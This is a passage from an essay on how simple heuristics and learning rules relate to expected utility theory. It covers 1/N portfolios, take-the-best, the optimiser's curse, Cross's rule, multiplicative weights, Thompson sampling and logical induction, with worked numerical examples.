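Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same difficulty. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) uses the term "open world" for decisions in which the agent doesn't know the possible states and outcomes in advance, and favours simple rules for such decisions. Most of the evidence for simple rules, however, comes from an intermediate case. An investor choosing among 25 funds, for example, can list the options and knows what a return is, but has to estimate how the funds will behave.

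### Dividing the money equally

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to find the portfolio with the best balance between average return and risk. To use his method with 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 measures of how the returns vary and move together. An investor who divides the money equally, a rule known as 1/N, doesn't have to estimate anything.

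DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 models of optimal choice on seven datasets. Many of the models included corrections for estimation error. None did consistently better than 1/N on returns from after the estimation period. The measures included the Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility) and the certainty-equivalent return (the safe return an investor would find exactly as good as the portfolio).

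DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal calculated that, for portfolios of 25 US assets, standard mean-variance optimisation would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among the assets. With 50 assets, it would need about 6,000 months. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months.

An example in their 2006 draft, *1/N*, shows how a small error can do so much damage. Two assets each have an average return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99 between their returns. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the standard method puts 635% of the money into that asset, financed by a short position of 535% in the other. The investor expects a return of about 14% but will still average 8%, with a volatility of 26% instead of 20%.

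Errors in average returns are the most harmful kind, and *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) notes that average returns are notoriously hard to estimate. Some investors therefore ignore them and just minimise risk. A version that also ruled out negative positions had the best Sharpe ratios of all the models in the 2006 draft, but it was not significantly better than 1/N on any dataset.

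Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, give a formula that explains the enormous data requirement. If there are many assets and even more months of data, the standard method achieves roughly this fraction of the best possible Sharpe ratio:

√((1 − η) / (1 + η/S²))

Here η is the number of assets divided by the number of months, and S is the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio. Suppose S is 0.144, close to the figure for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. With 25 assets and 120 months, the standard method achieves only 27% of the best possible ratio. If 1/N achieves 85%, the standard method needs about 3,200 months to match it.

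The 85% is an important assumption. Yuan and Zhou prove that 1/N approaches the optimum as the number of assets grows if a single common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks cancel out. They also find that combining 1/N with an estimated optimum beats 1/N alone when there are few assets relative to the amount of data.

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat 1/N on every dataset and measure, though more strategies than before beat it on some. On 11 industry portfolios, the standard method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.06, against 0.22 for 1/N. On a dataset of 24 portfolios, most of them sorted by the size and valuation of the companies, its Sharpe ratio was 0.42, against 0.19 for 1/N. But its certainty-equivalent return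 on the same dataset was only 0.34% a month, against 0.80% for 1/N. The certainty-equivalent return penalises very large positions and the Sharpe ratio doesn't, so which strategy is better depends on what the investor wants.

The best rule can also depend on how far ahead the investor is forecasting. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined 13 forecasts of the return on US shares above the safe rate. Equal weights minimise the variance of the combined error exactly when every row in the table of the errors' variances and covariances has the same sum, meaning that no forecast's errors overlap more with the whole group than another's do. Their method moves the weights closer to equality the more nearly the data meet this condition. The data came close for forecasts one month ahead, and the blended forecast predicted better than the historical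 average, although equal weights and estimated optimal weights each did worse than that average. Optimised weights did better for forecasts one or two years ahead. The gains shrank when Feng and colleagues extended the data to 2024.

### Predicting from a few examples

Psychologists have found similar results for everyday predictions. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger, using cues such as whether each has a university or a top football team. A rule called take-the-best checks the most reliable cue first, and stops at the first cue that differs between the cities. Another rule, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each city and ignores how reliable they are. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these rules with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue, on 20 datasets:

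| Method | Cues used, on average | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the original data best but predicted new data worst. Some of what it had learned was noise.

Later comparisons are larger and less one-sided. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, used 63 datasets. Tallying generally did best when there were very few examples to learn from. When the methods learned from half the objects in each dataset, logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no questions, was right 74.7% of the time, take-the-best 74.3% and tallying 72.5%. Choosing by a single cue was right 73.4% of the time, so the other cues added little.

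In *Simple Regression Models* (2017), Jan Malte Lichtenberg and Özgür Şimşek tested methods for predicting a quantity on 60 datasets. Simple methods, such as giving every cue an equal weight, often beat the most advanced ones, especially when data were scarce. At least one simple method did well on nearly every dataset, but none did well on all of them, so a person with a small sample still has to find out which one to use.

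Two recent tests fit this pattern. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) used a language model to write explicit rules for medical diagnosis. The rules had their clearest advantage with 10 to 100 training cases, and some statistical methods and neural networks overtook them as the number grew towards 3,000. *Potential of fast and frugal trees in factor investing* (2025) tested short sequences of yes-or-no questions on American share returns from 2010 to 2024. The sequences were competitive with ordinary regression, but logistic regression beat both.

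### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's average squared error into the square of its bias, its variance, and noise that no method could predict. Bias is how far the method's average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another.

For example, the owner of a chain of cafés wants to predict average daily sales at a new branch. The other branches sell 100 meals a day on average. The new one will really average 110, and its sales vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 30. The owner could simply guess 100, use the average of the first few days, or take the midpoint between the two. The average squared errors are as follows:

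| Days of data | Always guess 100 | Average of the data | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 225 | 81 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 36 | 100 | 25 | 31 |

The fixed guess has a bias of 10 and no variance. The average of the data has no bias, but its variance with four days of data is 30² / 4 = 225. The guess is better with fewer than nine days of data and worse with more. With either four or nine days, the midpoint between the guess and the average is better than both, so it is often best to give unreliable data less weight instead of ignoring them.

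Simple rules can have little bias. Suppose the correct weights for three cues are 4, 2 and 1. The first cue outweighs the other two combined, and the second outweighs the third, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as the full weighted sum. A simple rule can also lose no accuracy when one option is at least as good as the other on every cue. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* cites evidence that conditions like these are common in practice.

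The division into bias and variance depends on how bad mistakes of different sizes are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality, the simple sum holds for squared error but not if all mistakes are equally bad, however large. The café owner might not care about being wrong by 5 meals but go bankrupt if wrong by 40. The table would then not show which method to use.

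### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate creates a further problem. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Suppose a company is considering ten uncertain projects, each really worth 100, and estimates each value with a standard error of 10. The highest estimate will average about 115. If these are the only options, the company will be disappointed but won't have chosen badly. Now suppose the company also has a familiar project that it knows is worth 105. At least one of the ten estimates will exceed 105 over 97% of the time, so the company will nearly always reject the best project. Considering more uncertain projects would make this mistake even more likely.

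Smith and Winkler recommend a remedy from probability theory. If similar projects have usually been worth between about 95 and 105, the company should move each estimate four fifths of the way towards 100. An estimate of 115 then becomes 103, and the company keeps the familiar project. With this correction, it makes the mistake only about 6% of the time. It still chooses the option with the highest expected value, but it no longer treats a raw estimate as an expected value.

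The correction depends on knowing about similar projects. A company considering something unprecedented may not know how much to trust its estimates, and a wrong assumption could make it reject an excellent project.

### Planning less far ahead

In a long plan, small errors about each step can accumulate. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 20 now or attempt a 20-stage route with a reward of 100 at the end. It has a 90% chance of completing each stage but estimates 95%. It therefore estimates a 36% chance of reaching the end, when the true figure is 12%. The agent attempts the route because it values it at 36, but the route is worth only 12. An agent that looked only five stages ahead would see no reward on the route and take the 20.

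Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that this can happen more generally. An agent that has learned a model of its environment from limited data can find a better policy by planning over a shorter horizon, even if it cares about the distant future. If the model is exact, a shorter horizon saves time but cannot improve the plan.

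Jiang and colleagues explain this by counting the policies that the agent might end up with. If the agent knows the immediate rewards and looks only one step ahead, errors in its beliefs about later effects don't change its actions. As the horizon lengthens, different beliefs can lead to a larger number of policies, and the agent becomes more likely to choose a bad one because of noise in the data. A short horizon thus adds bias and reduces variance, like the café owner's fixed guess. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that shorter horizons may be especially useful when the agent can't see the full state of its environment.

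This justification for short-sightedness differs from the ones for greedy rules under a correct model. It doesn't always work. If the chance of completing each stage had been 95%, the agent that looked five stages ahead would have given up a route worth 36 for a payment of 20. The right horizon depends on how much the agent can trust its model. Jiang and colleagues judge the resulting policies by their rewards over the true horizon, not the shortened one.

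### Fit to the environment or lower expected loss?

Gigerenzer takes such results as evidence for what he calls ecological rationality. On this view, a rule is rational to the extent that it fits the environment in which someone uses it, whether or not the resulting choices obey any axioms. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) reject the traditional view that simple rules save effort at the expense of accuracy. If they are right, even people with unlimited time and computing power should use some simple rules.

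A decision theorist can reply that all of these comparisons measure expected loss or something close to it. Take-the-best's 71% accuracy is its average score when all mistakes count equally. A certainty-equivalent return is an investor's expected utility expressed as a safe return. On this view, a simple rule fits its environment when it has a lower expected loss there than its rivals, and "fit" has no other obvious meaning.

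Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, make this reply precise. They consider an agent that knows which way each cue points and starts with a prior belief about how much the cues matter. As the prior gets stronger, the data affect the weights less and the weights become more equal, until in the limit the agent is tallying. A different prior leads to take-the-best. They tested priors of many strengths on Czerlinski's 20 datasets, and on every dataset some intermediate strength did better than tallying. Even ordinary regression did better than tallying when both were given the cue directions. They conclude that simple rules succeed because they resemble suitable priors, and that ignoring information is never the best solution.

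Their conclusion is a little stronger than their evidence. The tests show that a better prior existed for each dataset, but someone with a single small sample would have to choose the prior's strength in advance, which tallying doesn't require. It is also unsurprising that theorists can find a prior to match a rule after seeing the rule succeed.

Other theorists have tried to derive simple rules from uncertainty. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that "robust" optimisation, in which an investor prepares for the worst of many possible models, approaches 1/N as the range of models grows. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) proves that an agent sufficiently unsure how reliable its evidence is should stop after a limited number of cues, and sometimes use take-the-best. Neither result defends ordinary expected utility, because the robust investor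 considers only the worst case and Bogdan's agent incurs a penalty for committing itself to a view of its own reliability. Without such a penalty, an expected utility maximiser with correct probabilities can't expect to lose by looking at another cue.

Both sides now expect simple rules to beat regression on small samples, so more contests of that kind would not settle the dispute. A better test would compare simple rules with a method that uses a prior, giving both the same background knowledge. The prior would be fixed before anyone sees the new data, for example by learning it from other datasets. If the method with the prior usually won, it would be hard to argue that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. If take-the-best or tallying still won, the decision theorist could blame the prior, but would have to admit that the theory hadn't helped anyone find a better one.

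Larger samples would also help to separate the explanations. If simple rules win only because they have less variance, their advantage should disappear as data accumulate, as it did in the medical study, but it could persist however much data there is if they win because the world keeps changing in ways that nobody listed. We can't yet tell from the portfolio results which explanation is right. Gelmini and Uberti found that using all the available past returns did not systematically beat 1/N, but they had at most about 500 months of data, far fewer than the 3,000 needed to overcome estimation error alone.

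Gigerenzer's view would be most useful if people could tell which rule fits an environment without first comparing the rules' losses there. The condition Feng and colleagues propose for equal weights is a promising example, because an investor can check how closely the data satisfy it before choosing the weights. But they derived the condition by minimising the variance of the forecast error, so decision theorists can claim it too.

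## Can learning rules be derived from principles of rationality?

Feng and colleagues derived their condition for equal weights long after investors had begun to use equal weights. Other theorists have tried something similar for learning, stating what a rational learner should achieve, or how its changes of mind should fit together, and then working out which rules qualify. Only some of these principles refer to expected payoffs.

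### A rule that improves on average

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a very simple learning rule. The agent has a probability of choosing each action, and each choice earns a payoff x between 0 and 1. If the agent chose an action that had probability p, the action's new probability is

p + x(1 − p)

and the agent multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − x. For example, an agent that picks one of two equally likely actions and receives 0.4 will pick that action with probability 70% next time. It doesn't have to remember earlier payoffs, estimate averages or know what the other action would have paid.

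The rule nevertheless raises the agent's expected payoff, on average, in any environment where the actions' mean payoffs differ and stay the same over time. Let p_a be the probability of action a, μ_a its mean payoff, and m the agent's expected payoff, which is the sum of p_a × μ_a over all the actions. With probability p_a the agent chooses a, which raises p_a by μ_a × (1 − p_a) on average. If it chooses another action b, p_a falls by μ_b × p_a on average. The expected change in p_a is therefore

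p_a × μ_a × (1 − p_a) − p_a × (m − p_a × μ_a) = p_a × (μ_a − m)

so actions with above-average payoffs tend to become more likely. To find the expected change in m, we multiply each of these changes by μ_a and add them up. Since the changes in probability sum to zero, the result equals

Σ p_a × (μ_a − m)²

This is the variance of the mean payoffs across actions, which is positive unless all the actions the agent might choose are equally good. If two equally likely actions have means of 0.6 and 0.4, m is 0.5 and each mean differs from it by 0.1, so the expected payoff rises by 0.1² = 0.01.

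Biologists know p_a × (μ_a − m) as the replicator equation, which describes how fast a type's share of a population grows if μ_a is the type's fitness. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin showed that Cross's learning rule follows this equation in the limit where each payoff changes the probabilities by a tiny amount. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers can likewise read the equation as the limit of a policy update.

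Like natural selection, Cross's rule can get stuck on an inferior option. Suppose there are two actions, each with a payoff of 1 or 0, and the chances of a 1 are 0.6 and 0.4. A payoff of 0 changes nothing, while a payoff of 1 raises the action's probability from p to p + (1 − p) = 1. The agent therefore repeats the first successful action forever. If the two actions start out equally likely, that action is the worse one 40% of the time. The expected long-run average payoff is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is better than the 0.5 from choosing at random but well below the 0.6 from always choosing the better action.

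Learning more slowly reduces the risk of settling on the worse action, but no fixed speed eliminates it. If each payoff moves the probabilities only a tenth as far, the risk falls to about 2%, though the agent needs on the order of a hundred rounds to settle instead of about two. In games, where each player's payoff depends on what the others do, *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017) points out that similar rules with a constant step size can settle on a combination of actions even when some player would do better by switching.

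### Why the response must be a straight line

Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, asked which learning rules improve an agent's performance from one period to the next in every environment, when the agent has very little information. Improvement could mean a higher expected payoff, which they call absolute expediency, or a higher probability of choosing the best actions, which they call monotonicity.

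All the rules with either property share a form. If the agent chose action b and received x, the probability of any other action a must change from p_a to

p_a − p_a × (A + Bx)

where A and B may depend on the two actions and the current probabilities, but not on x. The values of A and B also have to balance, so that no action gains on average when all have the same mean payoff. Cross's rule is the case where A is 0 and B is 1.

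The formula makes the agent's response linear in the payoff, and a nonlinear response can favour the worse action. Suppose an agent used √x in place of x in Cross's rule. An action that always yielded 0.49 would count as 0.7, while one that yielded 1 half the time and 0 otherwise would count as 0.5 on average. The agent would drift towards the first action, although the second has a higher mean payoff of 0.5. Any other nonlinear response has the same problem in some environment, and an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't rule that environment out.

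Börgers and colleagues found that many rules have these properties and that all such rules are related to the replicator equation. With only two actions, one absolutely expedient rule dominates all the others. *A note on absolutely expedient learning rules* (Oyarzun, 2014) later fully characterised the absolutely expedient rules. For all of them, the expected improvement is a quadratic expression in the differences between the actions' mean payoffs. For Cross's rule, this expression is the variance.

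This does derive learning rules from a principle about expected payoffs, but the principle is greedy, because it considers only the next step. It even forbids occasionally retrying an abandoned action, the obvious way to get unstuck, because retrying a bad action would lower the expected payoff in the next period, even if the agent might learn something useful from it. In *Learning and Risk Aversion*, Oyarzun and Sarin (2011) prove that if a rule leaves action probabilities unchanged on average whenever all actions have identical payoff distributions, it can never revive an action whose probability has reached zero.

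The agent that responds to √x may be rational. If x is an amount of money and the agent's utility is the square root of money, the sure 0.49 is the better option. Oyarzun and Sarin prove that for any continuous utility function, some learning rules will very probably settle on the action with the highest expected utility if they learn slowly enough. The new probability of the chosen action just has to follow the curve of the utility function as the payoff varies.

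One such rule comes from the organisation theorist James March. It replaces the x in Cross's rule with 1 − (1 − α)^x, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and allows payoffs above 1. If α is 0.5, a sure payoff of 1 counts as 0.5. A coin toss between nothing and a larger payoff counts as less than 0.5 on average, however large that payoff is, so a slow learner will probably settle on the sure payoff every time. An economist would call this agent extremely risk-averse, although it has no beliefs about the odds and uses no utility function.

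In a person or animal that already has the learning rule, the rule produces the behavior and expected utility only describes where the agent ends up. But someone designing an agent can use the theorem in the other direction, by deciding how much risk the agent should take and giving its learning rule the corresponding curve.

### Rules from symmetry

In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), the philosopher Simon Huttegger derives learning rules from requirements of consistency. His model is a classical result about prediction. Suppose someone observes a process with at least three possible results, such as a die that may be biased. They think the order of past results is irrelevant, so only the counts matter. They also think the probability of each result depends only on its own count and the total number of observations. Apart from some special cases, these two symmetry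 assumptions imply that the probability of result i next time is

(n_i + α_i) / (n + α)

where n_i is the number of times result i has occurred, n is the total number of observations, the constants α_i represent the observer's initial opinions, and α is the sum of those constants. If there are three possible results, each constant is 1, and the first result has occurred in 6 out of 10 trials, its probability next time is 7/13, or about 54%. A Bayesian with a suitable prior would make the same prediction, but the observer only has to count.

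An agent that sees only its own payoffs can't keep such counts for the actions it didn't take. Huttegger argues that the idea of consistent learning still applies to agents like this. One assumption is the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative probability of choosing A or B doesn't depend on what else is available. Someone twice as likely to order tea as coffee remains so when the café adds juice to the menu. It follows that every action has a weight, and the agent chooses each action with probability equal to its share of the total weight.

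Further assumptions concern how the weights change. The order of the agent's experiences should make no difference, and if a payoff updates two weights in the same way, the smaller should never become the larger. With some technical conditions, these assumptions lead to rules in which a given payoff always adds the same amount to the weight of the chosen action. The best-known example, which Alvin Roth and Ido Erev used to model people in economic experiments, adds the payoff itself.

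Cross's rule violates the assumption about order. Suppose an agent starts with equal probabilities and receives a payoff of 0.5 from action A, then 0.5 from action B. Under Cross's rule, the probability of A goes from 50% to 75% and then to 37.5%. If the payoffs come in the opposite order, it finishes at 62.5%. Under Roth and Erev's rule with initial weights of 1, both weights would be 1.5 after either order, so the probability of A would return to 50%. But Roth and Erev's rule doesn't have the properties that Börgers and colleagues require, because its response to payoffs is curved, which favours safe actions in the short run.

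So two reasonable principles lead to incompatible rules, and which rule is better depends on the environment. If the payoff distributions never change, the order of past payoffs is irrelevant, and a rule that gives extra weight to recent ones wastes information. Recent payoffs are better evidence when the distributions do change. Assuming symmetry is therefore partly a judgement about the world, and the derivation shows which rule suits an agent that has made it.

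Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a rule will produce good results reasonably quickly. Unlike Cross's rule, Roth and Erev's rule eventually finds the better of two actions with fixed, positive mean payoffs. But if the means are 0.6 and 0.4, the probability of choosing the worse action falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. None of the symmetry assumptions concerns the speed of learning. To see the effect of learning this slowly, we have to compare the agent's average payoff with the best available one, as expected utility theory recommends.

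### Satisficing with a moving target

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1996 that a kind of satisficer can learn to maximise expected utility. Their agent relies on its memory of past cases. When it faces the same problem repeatedly, it gives each action a score, which is the sum of

payoff − aspiration level

over all the times it took that action. An untried action has a score of 0. The agent always takes the action with the highest score.

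Suppose one action always pays 0.6 and another always pays 0.4. If the aspiration level is fixed at 0.3 and the agent starts with the worse action, that action's score rises by 0.1 each time and the agent never tries the other. If the level is fixed at 1, both actions fall short of it, by 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. The agent then keeps switching to whichever action has the smaller total shortfall, and ends up taking the better one only 60% of the time.

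Now suppose the aspiration level starts at 1 and, after each round, moves halfway towards the highest average payoff of any action so far. The agent soon tries both actions. As the level approaches 0.6, the better action barely falls short of it on average, while the worse one would still fall short by about 0.2. The agent therefore stays with the better action.

When payoffs are random, the best action may pay badly at first. The agent could then lower its aspirations to match an inferior action and keep choosing it. Gilboa and Schmeidler solve this by raising the aspiration level from time to time. This makes every action unsatisfactory for a while, so the agent tries them all again. If the increases never stop but become rare enough, the share of rounds in which the agent takes an action with the highest expected utility approaches 100%.

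The theorem brings Simon's satisficer closer to the maximiser, at least when the agent faces one unchanging problem for a very long time. The agent doesn't calculate expected utility, but Gilboa and Schmeidler needed the concept to distinguish aspiration rules that work from those that leave the agent content with too little.

### Learning without probabilities

All the agents so far face payoffs with fixed distributions. Another approach drops this assumption and promises only low regret compared with the best fixed option. A standard algorithm, multiplicative weights, starts by giving each of N options a weight of 1. In every round, the agent

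1. picks an option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and
2. sees what every option paid, and multiplies each weight by exp(ηx), where x is that option's payoff, between 0 and 1.

The constant η determines how fast the agent learns. The payoffs may follow any pattern. An opponent who knows the algorithm could even set them to do as much damage as possible, as long as the opponent can't predict the agent's random draws.

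The guarantee comes from calculating the final total weight in two ways. Suppose there are T rounds, the best option's payoffs add up to B, and the agent's expected payoffs add up to M. The best option's final weight is exp(ηB), so the total is at least that large. But the total starts at N and, by a standard inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, a round in which the agent's expected payoff is m multiplies it by at most exp(ηm + η²/8). Therefore

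exp(ηB) ≤ N × exp(ηM + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

B − M ≤ log(N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 log(N)/T), where it equals √(T log(N)/2). With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the agent's total expected regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. If the agent sees only the payoff of the option it picked, a variant called Exp3 still guarantees a total expected regret of at most about 680.

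This looks like a rival to Savage's theory because the agent needs no prior and the guarantee holds whatever happens. Savage's theory offers no comparable protection to an agent with the wrong prior.

But the guarantee assumes that the payoffs are given. It adds them across rounds and averages them over the agent's random draws, so they have to measure how far apart outcomes are in value, as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities do, and not just rank them. Suppose one option pays $100 half the time and otherwise nothing, and another always pays $40. If payoffs are in dollars, the first option is better on average, by 50 to 40. If they are the square roots of dollars, the second is better, by about 6.3 to 5. The same algorithm will therefore learn to favour different options depending on the utility function it is given. The sum of payoffs across rounds may also be the wrong objective, as it would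 be for Camara's investor, who cares about the square root of total income.

A fixed option can also be an easy benchmark to match. Suppose option A pays 1 in odd rounds and option B pays 1 in even rounds, and both pay nothing otherwise. An agent that tosses a coin every round has almost no regret, because it earns about half the maximum and so does each fixed option. An agent that noticed the pattern would earn about twice as much.

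*Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* (Abdelraouf and Shamma, 2026) shows that whether a rule with limited regret outperforms rules without that limit can depend on the environment. The paper studies the replicator equation, the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights, which keeps total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs. In one environment, where the payoffs of two options rise and fall in opposite directions, the replicator equation averages 0, and three rules without such a limit do better. In another, where one option always yields 0.5 and the other swings between −1 and 1, the same three rules average between 0.37 and 0.47, less than the replicator equation.

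Abdelraouf and Shamma also prove that, for every pattern of payoffs, an "anticipatory" version of the replicator rule, which uses a simple forecast of the payoffs, earns at least as much long-run average reward as the standard version. The standard version already guarantees low regret, so an agent could satisfy the principle and still have reason to prefer another algorithm. Abdelraouf and Shamma choose between the two low-regret rules by comparing the rewards each one earns.

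### A Bayesian rule with low regret

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses a prior and also has regret guarantees. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's average payoff. In every round it draws one value from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the result.

Suppose one option is known to succeed 70% of the time, and the success rate of another is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The agent draws a possible success rate for the uncertain option and picks that option if the draw exceeds 70%, which happens with probability 30%. This probability drops to 9% if the option is tried and fails, and rises to 51% if it succeeds. The agent explores less as it becomes more certain, so no one has to decide when exploration should stop.

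This is the same probability matching that lowers people's scores when they guess a random sequence of symbols. In that experiment, the guesses had no effect on what people learned, so matching had no benefit. In a bandit problem, occasionally choosing an option that looks worse can be worthwhile because the agent learns from the result.

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved that with 10 options and 10,000 rounds, Thompson sampling has an expected regret of at most about 339. If the agent also sees the payoffs of the options it didn't pick, their limit is about 107, the same as for multiplicative weights. The limit for multiplicative weights applies to every sequence of payoffs, but Russo and Van Roy's applies only to the average regret over the problems possible under the agent's prior, so an agent with a bad prior may do much worse.

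Thompson sampling updates beliefs by Bayes' rule but doesn't maximise expected utility. In the last round there is no reason to explore, yet the agent in the example would still pick the uncertain option 30% of the time, though its expected payoff is 0.5 against the other's 0.7. An agent that maximised expected utility over the whole game would stop exploring near the end, but it would have to plan ahead, perhaps by using the Gittins index if the problem allows it. Thompson sampling needs only a random draw for each option. The belief updating comes from expected utility theory, but the rule's inventor added the use of random draws to choose an option.

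### Beliefs that no fast trader can exploit

Thompson's agent is uncertain about facts it can observe, whereas Savage's bettor was uncertain about a digit of π, which follows from things the bettor already knows. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this second kind of uncertainty. If a digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, and a statement can't be less probable than another statement that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

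*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a computer can meet. It treats an agent's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives a statement a probability of 30%, anyone can buy or sell its share for 30 cents. New proofs arrive slowly, and the agent adjusts its prices from day to day. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while keeping its possible losses within a fixed limit.

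Suppose the agent always assigns a probability of 15% to the claim that a given remote digit of π is a 7. If nobody can predict such digits quickly, a fast trader can only expect about a tenth of them to be 7s. A trader who sells a share in each claim receives 15 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, gaining 5 cents per share without calculating a single digit. These profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's price has to approach 10 cents.

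A well-known argument for probability theory holds that a rational agent should never accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In the original argument, the bookmaker can use any logical fact, even one that would take a billion years to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues use a weaker version, in which the bookmaker can use only strategies that a fast program can generate.

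Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It goes through the possible traders, gradually combines them into one large trader, and sets prices at which this trader wouldn't buy or sell anything. They list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about logic. They designed the algorithm so that a computer can run it and nobody can exploit it in practice, which are two of these properties, and proved that ten more follow. For instance, the agent's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

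These results give good reason to think that the criterion captures something important about rational belief, but it is much weaker as a guide to building agents. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and its good properties may take an extremely long time to appear. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need. A logical inductor also only forms beliefs, and has no method for deciding what to think about or what to do.

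### Agents that hold hypotheses to their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. The agent faces a series of choices. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the payoff, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which may include every program that runs within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a payoff.

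A rational agent in their sense has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual payoffs on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher payoff than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have a reason to reject it, which means repeatedly following its recommendation and finding that the payoffs fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

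Such an agent can be built around an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the payoff it promises, or its balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder, charges it the bid and credits it with the actual payoff. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, so even one that has failed many times can eventually bid again.

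Suppose in every round the agent can either take a sure 0.6 or bet on a new remote binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.9 loses 0.4 on average whenever it wins the auction, and soon runs out of money. A hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises 0.6 breaks even every time. The agent therefore learns to take the sure 0.6 almost always, which seems right for anyone who can't predict the digits.

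Oesterheld and colleagues derive a result about expected utility from their definition, whose two conditions refer to payoffs but not to maximising expected utility. They prove that when the options are lotteries whose expected payoffs the agent's hypotheses can compute quickly, the agent comes to earn, on average, at least the expected payoff of the best lottery. If the options include a guaranteed payoff that a fast program can identify, the agent comes to earn at least that much.

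The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, always recommend a different option and predict the highest possible payoff for it, and the agent would never test the hypothesis. This requirement is modest compared with AIXI's, which no computer could meet.

Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement of rationality because it can conflict with earning more. In one of their examples, the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent picks the first option. That option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always picks the first option earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since the second would have paid 1. An agent that always picks the second has no regret but earns only 0.25. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational when the payoffs depend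 on a prediction of the agent's behaviour. In most problems the payoffs don't depend on the agent's probabilities, so the example doesn't count against keeping regret low in those cases.

The theory is also rather permissive. When two of these agents play a game against each other, they can settle into almost any pattern that gives each more than it could secure alone. They can even cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player would earn more by defecting, whatever the other did. Like Cross's rule, the theory covers only the payoff from the present decision, so it doesn't require an agent to accept less now in order to gain more from later decisions.

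The two conditions restrict only what happens in the long run, whereas multiplicative weights limits the loss after 10,000 rounds. An agent could bet on the digits of π in each of its first billion decisions, lose an average of 0.1 per bet, and still count as rational under the two conditions.

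## Has the theory guided the design of learning agents?

A derivation can show that a learning rule is reasonable even if it didn't help anyone invent the rule. To find out what the theory has contributed in practice, we have to look at where researchers got the objectives, yardsticks and algorithms for their learning agents.

### The Bellman equation

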